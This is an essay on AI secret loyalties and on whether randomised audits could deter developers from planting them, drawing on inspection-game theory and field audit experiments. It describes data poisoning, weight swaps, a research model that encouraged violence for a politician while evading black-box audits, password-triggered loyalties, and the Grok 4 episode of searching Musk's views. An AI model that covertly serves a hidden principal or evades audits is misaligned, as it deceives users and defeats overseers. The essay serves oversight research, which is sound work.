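# How Many Audits Would Deter an AI Developer from Implanting Hidden Allegiances

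## What is a hidden allegiance, and who could implant one?

An AI model has a hidden allegiance when someone has deliberately made it tend to advance a particular actor's interests without telling the people who use or oversee it. That actor, called the principal, could be a chief executive, a company, a politician or a state. Researchers usually call this a secret loyalty. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar for the research group Forethought, compares such a model to a spy, who appears to serve an institution while working for someone else.

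Hidden allegiances become more worrying as people hand more work over to models. Government staff in the United States now use the same few commercial systems to draft memos and summarise evidence. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a 2026 think-tank commentary, warns that a handful of developers could multiply their power through subtle nudges repeated at that scale. It proposes independent audits as a remedy, as do several other authors. Whether audits would deter anyone depends on what an implanter stands to gain and lose, which varies a good deal with who the implanter is.

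### How an allegiance gets into a model

A language model learns its behaviour from training data, unlike ordinary software, which programmers write line by line. The data is a vast amount of text and code, much of it from the public internet. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model is good at predicting what comes next. For practical purposes the weights are the model, so anyone who has the file containing them can run and copy it. Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples so that it behaves as, say, a helpful assistant. They usually also put written instructions, called a system prompt, before every conversation.

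Someone could implant an allegiance at any of these stages. In *AI Integrity*, a report on protecting models from tampering, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) consider the main route to be data poisoning, in which an attacker plants training examples that teach the unwanted behaviour. Poisoning the public text that models first learn from requires no access to the company, but the attacker cannot control which examples survive filtering or what the model learns from them. Poisoning the fine-tuning data usually takes an insider, who can study the filters and write examples that pass them. An attacker could also train a disloyal model separately and replace the real model's weights with those of the disloyal one. Behaviour taught through poisoned data is hard for an examiner to find because it is stored somewhere in the weights and not in a readable line of code.

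In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built a hidden allegiance in order to study it. They fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen-2.5, a family of models with openly available weights, on about 60,000 synthetic conversations. In some, the user held extreme views that would help one politician if acted on, and the model encouraged the user to act, even violently. In others, the extreme views were missing or the politician was different, and the model refused, which taught it to be selective. Outside the intended conditions, the model behaved like an ordinary assistant. Auditors who could only converse with it, and did not know the politician's name, could not reliably tell it from an unmodified model.

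### When it acts, and what it may do

A 2026 research agenda by Kwon and colleagues, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, sorts allegiances on two scales. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes both briefly. The first, activation breadth, is the range of circumstances in which the allegiance is active. A coding assistant that misbehaves only when a certain password appears in a file has a narrow allegiance, while one that considers in every conversation whether it could do something for its principal has a broad one.

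Action breadth is the range of things the model may then do. At the narrow end, it inserts the same security flaw every time. At the broad end, it does whatever seems useful, perhaps softening a critical paragraph in one report and recommending a friendly contractor in another.

The two scales are independent. For example, Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) describes a model that activates only when given a password but then pursues a broad goal. Running copies of the model pass the password to one another. The models that Lamerton and Roger trained are towards the narrow end of both scales, but not at the extreme, because a type of situation triggers them rather than a specific password, and the wording of their encouragement isn't fixed.

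An allegiance with a narrow trigger is hard for testers to find because they would have to hit on the trigger by chance. A model that acts broadly gives them more behaviour to examine, but a single slanted memo looks much like any other questionable judgement. The 2026 essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* expresses most concern about allegiances that are broad on at least one of the scales.

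### Open preferences, backdoors and accidents

A developer may favour someone openly, for example in a model spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Davidson and colleagues imagine a head of state who presses for military robots that obey his orders, and they consider such open loyalty dangerous in its own right. But people can see it and contest it. Kwon and colleagues think governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with declared loyalties, whereas an implanter designs a secret loyalty to escape all three.

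In an ordinary backdoor, the attacker chooses a fixed trigger and a fixed response in advance, such as writing vulnerable code when the prompt mentions the year 2026. Kwon (2026), in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, argues that with a secret loyalty, the attacker instead supplies a goal and the model works out what would serve it. Unlike a model with an ordinary backdoor, this model needs some representation of who the principal is and what the principal wants, and some sense of whether acting now would be prudent.

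The difference affects how an auditor would search. Neural Cleanse, an established method, calculates the smallest change to an input that would make a model give each possible answer. If a tiny change is enough for one answer, a trigger has probably created a shortcut to it. A model that judges for itself when to act may contain no such shortcut. But only a limited number of people and institutions would be worth making a model loyal to. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates roughly 25 high-priority principals, with another 500 to 2,000 counting every technical insider with access to training. An auditor could at least test for loyalty to these principals by name.

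Researchers define hidden allegiances differently. Davidson and colleagues reserve the term "secret loyalty" for models that flexibly pursue their controller's interests, and exclude those with only a few abnormal behaviours chosen in advance. The later agenda includes narrow cases, and Lamerton and Roger describe a continuous spectrum from backdoors to broad loyalties. The broader definition suits the question of deterrence better because someone who plants a crude trigger for a principal's benefit takes much the same gamble as someone who plants a subtle goal.

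Models also pick up favouritism that nobody intended. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested eight leading models by asking them to recommend for or against investments at a fictional company, with costs up front and payoffs later. The models could read a document showing that the chief executive's bonus depended on an operating-income target, and the researchers varied whether the company was on course to reach it. Across 5,757 trials, the models skewed their advice towards the executive's personal interest without being told to. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026), a preregistered study, asked various models 25 kinds of question about stories involving AI companies, and used other models to grade the answers for language, content and completeness. Some systems played down their own makers' controversies more than those of other companies.

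Neither result shows that anyone implanted an allegiance. This matters for deterrence because a penalty can only influence someone who is making a choice. Also, if many models lean towards their makers by accident, an implanter whose model comes under suspicion can plausibly claim that its allegiance was accidental too.

### The case of Grok 4

The best-known public case has this ambiguity. In July 2025, users of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinion before giving its own. In *Grok*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) describes asking it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. Its displayed reasoning included a search of the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject, and it answered "Israel". Another user saw it search for Grok's own earlier statements instead and answer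 "Palestine".

Willison found no instruction that would explain this. The model readily repeated its system prompt, which included an instruction to look for sources representing all parties to a controversy. His best guess was that the model could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner, and so looked for Musk's views when a question called for an opinion. He thought there was a good chance nobody had intended this. xAI gave much the same account in a statement on 15 July, saying that the model reasons that as an AI it has no opinion, then searches for what xAI or Musk has said "to align itself with the company". xAI added a line to the prompt requiring independent analysis. It also said it was working on a fix to the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk’s views* (2025).

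Nothing public shows that anyone implanted the habit, and someone who wanted to keep it secret probably wouldn't have let the model display its search queries. From the outside, though, it looked like an allegiance, because the model had an undisclosed tendency to look up one man's views on political questions. Users spotted it within days of the launch because they could read the searches. But the Arizona Daily Star reported at the time that xAI had not published a system card, the technical description that AI companies typically provide with a new model, so outsiders largely had to take the company's word for the cause.

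### Leaders, insiders and suppliers

Davidson and colleagues think the most likely beneficiary of a secret loyalty is an executive at a leading AI developer. Executives often have the authority to override security controls, as Banerjee and Aarne note, and they can explain unusual access as a business need. In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues still judged it very difficult to secretly implant an allegiance in a prominent model because it would take so much technical work. They expected this to change as AI systems take over AI research. A chief executive could then direct those systems to do the work, and there might be no human colleague involved who could object.

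In the worst case that Davidson and colleagues describe, a model that helps build its successors passes the allegiance on to each new generation, until systems loyal to the executive run parts of the government and the armed forces and can stage a coup. The executive need not have planned this from the start. The researchers find it most plausible that such a person begins by seeking much more moderate power, such as quiet influence over policy and public debate.

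The principal may also be outside the company. The Foundation for American Innovation points to the US executive branch's leverage over developers through government contracts, export licences for chips and antitrust enforcement. Officials could press a developer to build in a preference for them, or the developer could do so unprompted, anticipating their wishes. A company's leaders have the most to lose if an audit finds a hidden allegiance, but they also have more say than anyone else over what the auditor sees.

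When an employee acts alone, the employer is a victim too. Banerjee and Aarne list the likely motives as ideology, recruitment by a foreign intelligence service and personal grievance. The public record so far shows meddling but no proven hidden allegiances. In 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern who had allegedly "maliciously interfered" with the training of its models (Fortune, 2024). ByteDance later sued the intern for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million). TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports that the alleged motive was discontent over how resources were allocated.

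In May 2025 Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball and video games. xAI said an employee had made an unauthorised change that directed the answers. In February the company had also blamed an employee for an instruction to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump (Newsday, 2025).

An employer whose employee implanted a hidden allegiance without the leadership's knowledge has good reason to welcome an auditor. But leaders who were responsible themselves would also blame a rogue employee, and an outsider who sees only the finished model has little way to tell who did it.

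A supplier provides data, base models, tools or services to a developer, and can compromise a model without entering the developer's premises. Even outsiders have done something similar. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on that text, which gave users a way around the model's safeguards. Banerjee and Aarne also cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters (weights). A firm that sells a developer data for fine-tuning would have a much more reliable way to plant one.

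A supplier could affect many organisations through one model. A compromised coding model, for example, could put flaws into the software of every bank and ministry that uses it, which would interest a foreign state more than an ordinary business. Banerjee and Aarne think criminals seeking money would gain little from this. Someone could tilt a model's financial advice towards certain shares and buy them beforehand, but theft and ransomware pay better for less effort. A supplier is also harder to trace, because the auditor finds the allegiance in the developer's product and needs good records of where the data came from to follow it back any further.

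Researchers disagree somewhat about who poses the greatest threat. Davidson and colleagues put executives first. Banerjee and Aarne rate states as the likeliest attackers and insiders as moderately likely, though they single out executives for particular scrutiny. They probably differ partly because Davidson and colleagues write about seizing power with AI far more capable than today's, while Banerjee and Aarne write about national security.

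### Deterring, catching and blocking

In an audit, people outside the developer examine a model, its training records or the developer itself. Black-box auditors see only the model's inputs and outputs, while white-box auditors can also inspect its internal workings. Either kind of audit can miss an allegiance or raise a false alarm by reporting one that does not exist. The detection probability, written *d*, is the chance that one audit finds an allegiance that is present. If *d* is 0.3, seven in ten models with a hidden allegiance pass the audit.

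False alarms can outnumber correct detections. Suppose, for illustration, that ten in every thousand models carry a hidden allegiance, and that audits catch half of those and wrongly flag 5% of the clean models. For every thousand models, audits would then correctly flag five and wrongly flag about fifty. Automatic punishment would fall mostly on innocent developers, and developers who expect to be accused either way have less reason to stay honest.

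An audit can detect a hidden allegiance only after someone has implanted it, but the prospect of an audit can deter a person who is still deciding. Whether it does depends on what that person expects the audit to find and what they expect to happen next. An audit therefore deters only people who know about it, however good it is at catching implanters, and even a mediocre one might deter them without ever finding anything if the penalty is ruinous. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* sets deterrence as the goal, reasoning that implanting need not be impossible if it is a bad enough bet, and argues that deterrence requires both credible detection and a credible response.

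Blocking can work however a would-be attacker weighs the risks and gains. Access controls and cryptographic signatures on the weights can keep an allegiance out, and monitoring a model at work can stop it from acting on one that is already there. These measures also help deterrence, because the first two make an attempt harder and monitoring reduces what an allegiance can achieve. Audits without blocking leave a gap, because someone could replace the audited model with a different one. Forethought suspected in a January 2026 research note that leading developers audit their trained models but cannot reliably prevent such a swap.

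## When does the risk of an audit make implanting one a losing bet?

Someone tempted to implant a hidden allegiance faces much the same calculation as a passenger tempted to skip the fare. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that people break a rule when what they gain outweighs the punishment they expect. In the simplest version, the gain, *G*, is what the implanter wins if the allegiance goes unpunished, and the penalty, *L*, is what the implanter loses if an audit finds it and punishment follows. Staying honest has a payoff of zero. Comparing *G* and *L* takes judgement, since one might be political influence and the other a prison sentence, but only their ratio matters.

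Suppose the implanter gets caught and punished with probability *x*. On average, implanting then brings in (1 − *x*)*G* − *xL*. This falls to zero once *x* reaches the deterrence threshold:

*T* = *G*/(*G* + *L*)

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same condition for a state deciding whether to break an arms-control treaty.

An audit takes place with some probability *p* and has a detection probability of *d*. If every detection leads to punishment, implanting stops paying when *pd* ≥ *T*, so the auditor must check at least a share *T*/*d* of models. Here is that share for three sizes of penalty and three qualities of audit:

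| Penalty | Threshold *T* | *d* = 0.3 | *d* = 0.5 | *d* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *L* = 10*G* | 9.1% | 30.3% | 18.2% | 9.6% |
| *L* = *G* | 50% | impossible | 100% | 52.6% |
| *L* = *G*/10 | 90.9% | impossible | impossible | 95.7% |

"Impossible" means that implanting would still be profitable even if every model were audited once, which is the case whenever *d* is below *T*. Even if every model is audited, the penalty must be at least 2⅓ times the gain to deter anyone when an audit catches 30% of allegiances, but only a nineteenth of the gain when it catches 95%.

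The threshold depends on whether punishment takes away the gain. In *Public Enforcement of Law*, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) assume that offenders keep their gain and pay a fine. If the fine is *F*, the net loss *L* is *F* − *G*, and the threshold becomes *G*/*F*. A fine equal to the gain then deters nobody unless punishment is certain, in which case the implanter breaks even. Some allegiances would produce gains that survive punishment. For example, if a model has spent a year steering contracts to its principal's friends, an audit can end the arrangement but may not recover the money.

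Polinsky and Shavell also explain that economists have liked large penalties because they allow far fewer inspections. A $4,000 fine with a 25% chance of detection costs an offender $1,000 on average, and so does a $10,000 fine with a 10% chance. Similarly, if *d* is 0.5, raising the penalty for a hidden allegiance from 10*G* to 20*G* cuts the necessary audit rate from 18.2% to 9.5%. Penalties can't be raised indefinitely, because nobody can pay a fine larger than their wealth. This approach also assumes that the authority keeps auditing at the rate it chose.

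### When the auditor is calculating too

The political scientist George Tsebelis thought economists had overlooked the other side's reasoning. In *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (1989), he used the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for treating a rational opponent like the weather. The chance of rain doesn't depend on whether you own an umbrella, but the police decide where to patrol partly by thinking about who is likely to speed.

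An inspection game includes both sides. In the simplest version, an auditor decides whether to check one model while its developer decides whether to implant an allegiance, and neither sees the other's choice first. Let *c* be the cost of an audit and *H* the harm that an undetected allegiance does, as the auditor values it. For simplicity, suppose that detection averts all of the harm. The average payoffs are:

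| | Developer stays honest | Developer implants |
|---|---|---|
| **Auditor checks** | auditor −*c*, developer 0 | auditor −*c* − (1 − *d*)*H*, developer (1 − *d*)*G* − *dL* |
| **Auditor does not check** | auditor 0, developer 0 | auditor −*H*, developer *G* |

Suppose that auditing a developer who has implanted a hidden allegiance is worth the cost, and that a developer who was sure to be audited would not implant one. Then no pair of fixed choices is stable. If the developer is honest, the auditor would rather save the money. If the auditor never audits, the developer would rather implant an allegiance. Auditing then becomes worthwhile, which makes honesty the better choice again. The only stable outcome is a mixed equilibrium, in which each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other side nothing to gain by changing its behaviour.

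The developer is indifferent when *G* = *pd*(*G* + *L*), which gives an audit rate of *T*/*d*, the same as before. The auditor is indifferent when the harm that an audit can expect to avert equals its cost. If the developer implants with probability *v*, that means *vdH* = *c*, so the violation rate is:

*v* = *c*/(*dH*)

The penalty does not appear in this formula. If an audit costs 1 unit, an undetected allegiance does 20 units of harm, *d* is 0.5 and *L* is 10*G*, then the auditor checks 18.2% of the time and the developer implants 10% of the time. Doubling the penalty lowers the audit rate to 9.5% but leaves the violation rate at 10%. Among a thousand such developers, a hundred would implant an allegiance either way, but the audits would catch about five of them instead of nine.

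This is the penalty paradox, which Tsebelis developed further in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (1990). A heavier penalty makes violations less attractive, so the enforcer can check less often, which makes violations attractive again. He concluded that a government that wants less crime should change the payoffs of the police. For audits, that would mean making them cheaper or more accurate, or making the auditor lose more when it misses an allegiance. In the example, halving the cost of an audit halves the violation rate from 10% to 5%.

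In 1997 Munich's city treasurer complained that ticket inspectors on public transport brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus modelled the problem and found that the transport association should check each passenger with a probability equal to the fare divided by the fine. In equilibrium, the share of passengers who dodge equals the cost of checking one passenger divided by the fine. A higher fine therefore reduces dodging, because the association keeps the money and so gains more from each catch. This is consistent with the paradox, which requires that the enforcer gets nothing from the penalty itself, as Franckx (2002) points out in *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices*. A regulator could give AI auditors a share of the fines, but this would also give them a reason to accuse honest developers.

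### How far the paradox reaches

In the main reply, *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992) showed that the paradox disappears if the enforcer moves first, by setting a policy and sticking to it. If both sides move at once, the paradox holds only when the choices are all-or-nothing and the change in payoffs is small. They compared this to a shopper who can buy either fifty apples or none. A modest price cut may not change what the shopper buys, but the same shopper would have bought two or three apples if they were sold singly. An implanter may well have intermediate options, such as an allegiance that acts less often or seeks less for its principal, and a heavier penalty could make those more attractive than an ambitious one.

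The size of the change also matters in the audit game above. With *d* at 0.5, a penalty smaller than the gain cannot deter even if an audit is certain, so the developer always implants an allegiance and the auditor always checks. Once the penalty exceeds the gain, the violation rate drops from 100% to 10%, and raising the penalty further doesn't change it. Franckx, who modelled several levels of compliance, likewise found that small changes in fines don't change the equilibrium but large ones can. Franckx also found that if inspecting costs more than a catch is worth to the inspector, nobody inspects, everybody cheats and the fine has no effect. AI auditors could end up in that position if audits are expensive and rarely find anything.

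Tsebelis defended his original result in *Penalty and Crime* (1993), reaching it again with two richer models, one of which gave the players more than two options. Weissing and Ostrom (1991) had concluded that his argument holds in some games but not in others. The paradox seems best read as a warning about auditors who can choose their effort from day to day. Experiments are needed to test how closely real auditors and developers behave like the players in the game.

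Researchers have recently met the same problem in training AI models. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) had one model solve programming problems while another checked its code. Heavier penalties for wrong answers deter the solver, but then the checker has little to catch, while checking takes as many resources as before. In the mixed equilibrium they derive, how often the solver behaves well depends on the checker's incentives, including its penalty for a false alarm. They note that players who adjust gradually don't generally settle at this equilibrium, so they kept changing the rewards during training. Their method reduced hallucinated code by 52% compared with their best baseline. The players in this study are neural networks, but regulators who adjust gradually might also alternate between crackdowns and neglect.

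### What changes when the auditor is bound

The mathematician Michael Maschler showed in 1966 that an inspector does better by publicly committing to random inspections at a stated rate than by choosing from day to day whether to inspect. Game theorists call this inspector leadership. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) gives a simple proof for games with two choices on each side.

If the auditor in the same example has bound itself to a rate, the developer knows that rate but not whether this particular model will be checked. The developer does better by implanting when the rate is below 18.2% and by staying honest when it is above. At exactly 18.2% the developer is indifferent, but von Stengel shows that honesty is the only stable response, because the auditor could otherwise secure it by raising the rate slightly. The proof requires that the auditor, while inspecting at that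 rate, prefers an honest developer to a dishonest one, which is hardly in doubt here.

The audit rate is therefore the same as without commitment, but violations fall from 10% to zero. The auditor's expected loss falls from 2 units, counting both audits and harm, to 0.18 units, which is the cost of the audits alone. The developer's expected payoff is zero in both cases. The auditor does better because it can no longer stop auditing when the developer behaves well. The penalty paradox also disappears, since doubling the penalty now roughly halves the cost of auditing without bringing back any violations.

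But a bound auditor has to keep paying for audits it expects will find nothing. An agency with a tight budget and a clean record would be tempted to skip some, and a developer who foresees this has no reason to believe the announcement. Von Stengel imagines a "roulette wheel" whose odds others can verify, and suggests that a treaty could set the overall frequency of inspections and a public method for drawing them at random.

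An AI regulator could similarly publish a list of eligible models and a rule for selecting from it using the numbers drawn in a future national lottery. Anyone could then work out which models the regulator had to audit and ask for evidence that it had done so. A law could set the minimum audit rate. If the legislature also paid for the audits in advance, from a fund reserved for them, the regulator would save no money by skipping one. Developers would need to grant access before the draw, because otherwise those with something to hide could refuse afterwards.

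Deterrence depends on the product of *p* and *d*, but a public draw proves only that an audit took place. An auditor could keep *p* at the promised level and still lower *d* by running only a few standard tests, so the promise has to cover the content of an audit as well as the number. The draw must also come as a surprise. Avenhaus suggests that Munich's inspectors lost money partly because regular fare dodgers recognised them before they could check anyone. A developer with advance notice could replace the disloyal model with a clean one, so it should have to fix the weights it will hand over before it learns whether they will be audited. It should also never be able to tell that the auditor has used up its budget, because in von Stengel's game with several rounds, the inspected party behaves while inspections remain and cheats once they run out.

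### What false alarms do

So far, an honest developer has had nothing to fear from an audit. Let φ be the probability that an audit of a clean model raises a false alarm, and suppose that the full penalty follows every alarm. An honest developer then expects to lose *p*φ*L*, while an implanter still expects *G* − *pd*(*G* + *L*). Honesty is at least as good a choice when:

*p* ≥ *G*/(*d*(*G* + *L*) − φ*L*)

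With *d* at 0.5, *L* at 10*G* and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the auditor has to check 20% of models instead of 18.2%. Each honest developer then runs a 1% risk of an undeserved penalty, which is an average loss of a tenth of *G*.

Higher false-alarm rates weaken deterrence more. In this example, a false-alarm rate of 45% would force the auditor to check every model, and above that no audit rate would deter. If audits flag clean models as often as disloyal ones, they deter nobody, however large the penalty. According to Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), a standard result in the economics of law enforcement is that convicting the innocent harms deterrence as much as acquitting the guilty. Similarly, in the formula above, when the penalty is large, an extra percentage point of false alarms harms deterrence almost as much as losing a percentage point of detection.

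False alarms also make it harder for the auditor to keep its promise. If commitment deters all implanting, every alarm is false. A regulator that believes deterrence has worked would then have to punish developers it has good reason to think innocent. If it stops punishing, implanting becomes worthwhile again. It would do better to follow each alarm with a second, more thorough investigation and punish only if that confirms the finding. This lowers φ, but it also lowers *d* if the second investigation clears some guilty developers.

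Avenhaus allows for something like this by assuming that a false alarm harms the accused less than a true detection does. He also lets the inspector choose how much evidence to require before raising an alarm, where requiring more means fewer false alarms but more missed violations. He finds that when false alarms are possible and the inspector has not committed to a standard of evidence, consistently legal behaviour is not an equilibrium. An inspector that credibly announces its standard can restore that equilibrium, and does best by choosing the lowest false-alarm rate that still deters cheating.

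### What the calculation takes for granted

All of this assumes that the implanter weighs the expected gain against the expected loss. An employee acting out of ideology or rage may not care about *L*. Even people who do calculate may not weigh risks according to the formula. Polinsky and Shavell note that people who dislike risk are easier to deter with fines than the average loss would suggest. Prison can deter less than the average loss would suggest, because the first years may be the worst and people discount those far in the future. Doubling a sentence may therefore deter less than doubling the chance of detection.

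The auditor also needs to know roughly what the implanter stands to gain and lose, because near the threshold a small error can make deterrence fail. Suppose the auditor checks 18.2% of models because it believes the penalty is ten times the gain. If the penalty is really eight times the gain, implanting is a winning bet and a calculating developer will do it. The auditor should therefore aim well above its best estimate of the threshold. The threshold also varies from person to person. A 10% combined chance of an audit and a detection deters only people for whom the penalty is at least nine times the gain. It probably wouldn't have the same effect on an intern with a grudge as on a chief executive seeking control of a government.

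Finally, someone must still be able to impose the penalty when the audit results come in. Courts can still punish an employee who plants a backdoor. But in the worst case Davidson and colleagues describe, the allegiance helps an executive take over the state. If the takeover succeeds before anyone finds the allegiance, *L* falls to zero and *T* rises to 1, so an audit would have to find it while a court could still punish the executive.

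## Do people and organisations respond to audits as the theory says?

Experiments can test both the deterrence threshold and the penalty paradox, in which inspectors respond to a heavier penalty by inspecting less often and violations stay the same. Researchers have tested the theory on volunteers playing for money, and several governments have worked with economists to randomise real audits.

### Inspection games in the laboratory

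Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, divided 196 people into potential thieves and inspectors. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, describe the game in detail. Participants first earned money in a quiz, then played 30 rounds in anonymous groups of four that changed every round. Each group had two people who could steal from each other and one inspector for each of them. A thief gained 5 points from a theft, and the victim lost 10. An inspector could pay 5 points to find out whether the person they were assigned had stolen, and earned 10 points for catching a theft. Everyone played 15 rounds with a mild penalty, under which a caught thief lost 6 points, and 15 with a harsh one, under which a caught thief lost 25.

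Caught thieves kept what they had stolen, so the threshold was 5/6, or 83%, under the mild penalty and 5/25, or 20%, under the harsh one. In equilibrium, inspectors check at exactly those rates, and people steal half the time under either penalty. The observed figures below are the range for the middle half of the rounds:

| Penalty | Thefts, predicted | Thefts, observed | Checks, predicted | Checks, observed |
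|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, played first | 50% | 54–66% | 83% | 48–56% |
| Mild, played second | 50% | 64–72% | 83% | 54–64% |
| Harsh, played first | 50% | 44–52% | 20% | 42–56% |
| Harsh, played second | 50% | 33–46% | 20% | 31–40% |

The harsh penalty made inspectors check less, as Tsebelis's penalty paradox predicts. But they cut back much less than the theory predicts, so stealing led to a loss on average. The theft rate fell by about 20 percentage points, whereas the paradox predicts no change.

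The potential thieves didn't follow the theory closely either. When inspectors checked 31–40% of the time under the harsh penalty, a theft lost the thief about 3 to 5 points on average, yet people stole at least a third of the time. Under the mild penalty, theft was profitable on average, but people passed up roughly a third of their chances to steal. Rauhut and Junker reproduced this pattern with simulated players whose decisions were about half calculation and half chance. If real implanters behave similarly, an audit rate slightly above the threshold would discourage some of them, but far from all.

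*Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) compared fines with bonuses. In each round, a worker chose high or low effort while an employer decided whether to pay for an inspection. Standard theory predicts that fines for shirking reduce shirking, but that bonuses for hard work increase it, because an employer who has to pay bonuses has less reason to inspect. In the experiment, fines did deter shirking. Bonuses did not make people work harder, according to *Bankers, beware*, a briefing on the study, and the joint earnings of workers and employers were 19% higher with fines. This is a reason to be wary of rewarding AI developers for passing audits, at least if the reward comes out of the auditor's budget.

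### Village roads in Indonesia

The inspectors in these games decided in each round whether to inspect. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) tested what happens when an audit agency commits itself in advance. The study covered 608 villages in Java that were about to surface a road, with an average budget of about $9,000. The government normally audited about 4% of such projects, but officials in 283 randomly chosen villages learned before construction began that an audit was certain.

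To measure theft independently of the audits, engineers dug holes in the finished roads and estimated how much sand, rock and gravel had gone into them. Surveyors collected local prices and asked workers about their wages. Olken also had four short test roads built to find out how much material is lost when nobody steals.

In villages with the usual audit risk, 27.7% of reported spending on the main road materials and labour was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected an audit. The difference depends on the statistical method, but Olken puts it at about eight percentage points, or 30% of the level under the usual audit risk.

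Almost a fifth of the money still disappeared when an audit was certain. Olken's explanation is that officials could be audited without being punished. The auditors found problems in 90% of the villages, but these were mostly poor procedure, such as missing receipts or unwritten tenders. Such problems looked suspicious but did not prove theft, and prosecutions of village officials were rare. Officials had more to fear from voters and from the public meeting at which the auditors read out their findings. Olken estimates that the threat of an audit reduced missing spending to about 6% in villages where the head was up for re-election within two years.

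Some officials may have switched to a kind of favouritism that the auditors did not examine. Relatives of the person running the project were 14 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road in audited villages than in other villages. This is a large difference, since only 30% of all households had such work.

Audits may also have displaced other scrutiny. In some villages, Olken had hundreds of residents invited to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) found in *Monitoring Corruption* that measures like this reduced missing spending considerably in villages without an audit but had no such effect in villages with one. AI models also have unofficial monitors, such as the users who noticed Grok 4 searching for Musk's opinions. An audit regime would achieve less if these monitors stopped looking because of it.

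### Brazil's audit lottery

In 2003 Brazil's federal audit agency began using the machinery of a popular national lottery to choose municipalities for audit, and showing the results on television. This is much like the verifiable random draw that von Stengel recommends. For *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction*, Zamboni and Litschig (2011) worked with the agency to raise the audit risk for 120 randomly chosen municipalities from about 5% a year to 25%. Each of the 120 mayors received a letter explaining that auditors would visit 30 of these municipalities a year later.

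The higher risk reduced corruption in public purchasing. The share of audited money involved in corruption fell by about 10 percentage points, and the share of purchases with evidence of corruption fell by about 15. But local health services, where patients complained of absent doctors and clinics closed during opening hours, did not measurably improve.

The municipalities, the auditors and the increase in audit risk were the same in both cases. Zamboni and Litschig suggest that the responses differed because of what auditors could prove and what penalties could follow. Purchasing officials must document every step, and they can go to prison. Health workers risk losing their jobs at most, and they can deny that a clinic was closed because an auditor who arrives months later cannot check.

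The researchers also looked at cash payments to poor families and found no effect, but families and officials were already following the rules. Neighbours and programme managers can fairly easily see a family's income and number of children, so cheats probably risked exposure even without an audit.

### Threatened audits and past audits

Going through an audit changes people's behaviour, apparently because they learn from it. It would not if they already knew the risk of an audit exactly. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, compared Brazilian municipalities that the audit lottery had selected before with those it was selecting for the first time. Auditors found about 8% fewer acts of corruption in the previously audited municipalities, but no less mismanagement.

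Brazilian mayors could not predict how many audit lotteries the agency would hold during their term, since it held seven in some years and only one in others. They therefore had reason to keep learning about their risk of audit, and they learned partly from audits of neighbouring municipalities. Each additional audited neighbour reduced corruption by 7.5% in municipalities with a local AM radio station and by 10.4% in those with local television. Neighbouring audits had no detectable effect in municipalities without local media.

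A Danish experiment separated the effect of a past audit from that of a threatened one. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2010), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, worked with the tax authority on a sample of about 42,800 taxpayers. In 2007 the authority audited half of them thoroughly and without warning, and did not audit the rest. The following year it randomly assigned employees from both halves to receive a letter saying they would certainly be audited, a letter saying they had a 50% chance of being audited, or no letter.

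A year after the audits, the audited half had increased their reported income by 2,554 kroner (about $500) more than the other half, which was 45% of the average amount the audits had uncovered. The letters raised the share of employees who changed their pre-filled tax return from 13.4% to 15.0%, and nearly all the additional changes increased the tax they owed. The letter saying an audit was certain had about twice the effect of the one giving a 50% chance. The letters had less effect on people audited the year before, probably because they already expected scrutiny.

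Newer research also suggests that a real audit has a stronger effect than a warning. *Hard versus Soft Intervention* (2026) compared 1,974 randomised audits of firms with 8,000 letters. The audits increased payroll tax payments immediately, and the effect was still visible two years later. The letters had a weaker effect. In the United States, Axios' *IRS deterrence effect is under fire* (2025) reports an estimate that each dollar spent auditing the top tenth of earners brings in $12, largely because the people audited comply better afterwards.

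But warnings are much cheaper, and they work on organisations as well as individuals. *Location Matters* (Dong, Satyadini and Sinning, 2025) reports an experiment with 12,000 small Indonesian businesses in which threatening letters raised tax payments more than letters that gave information or described what taxes pay for.

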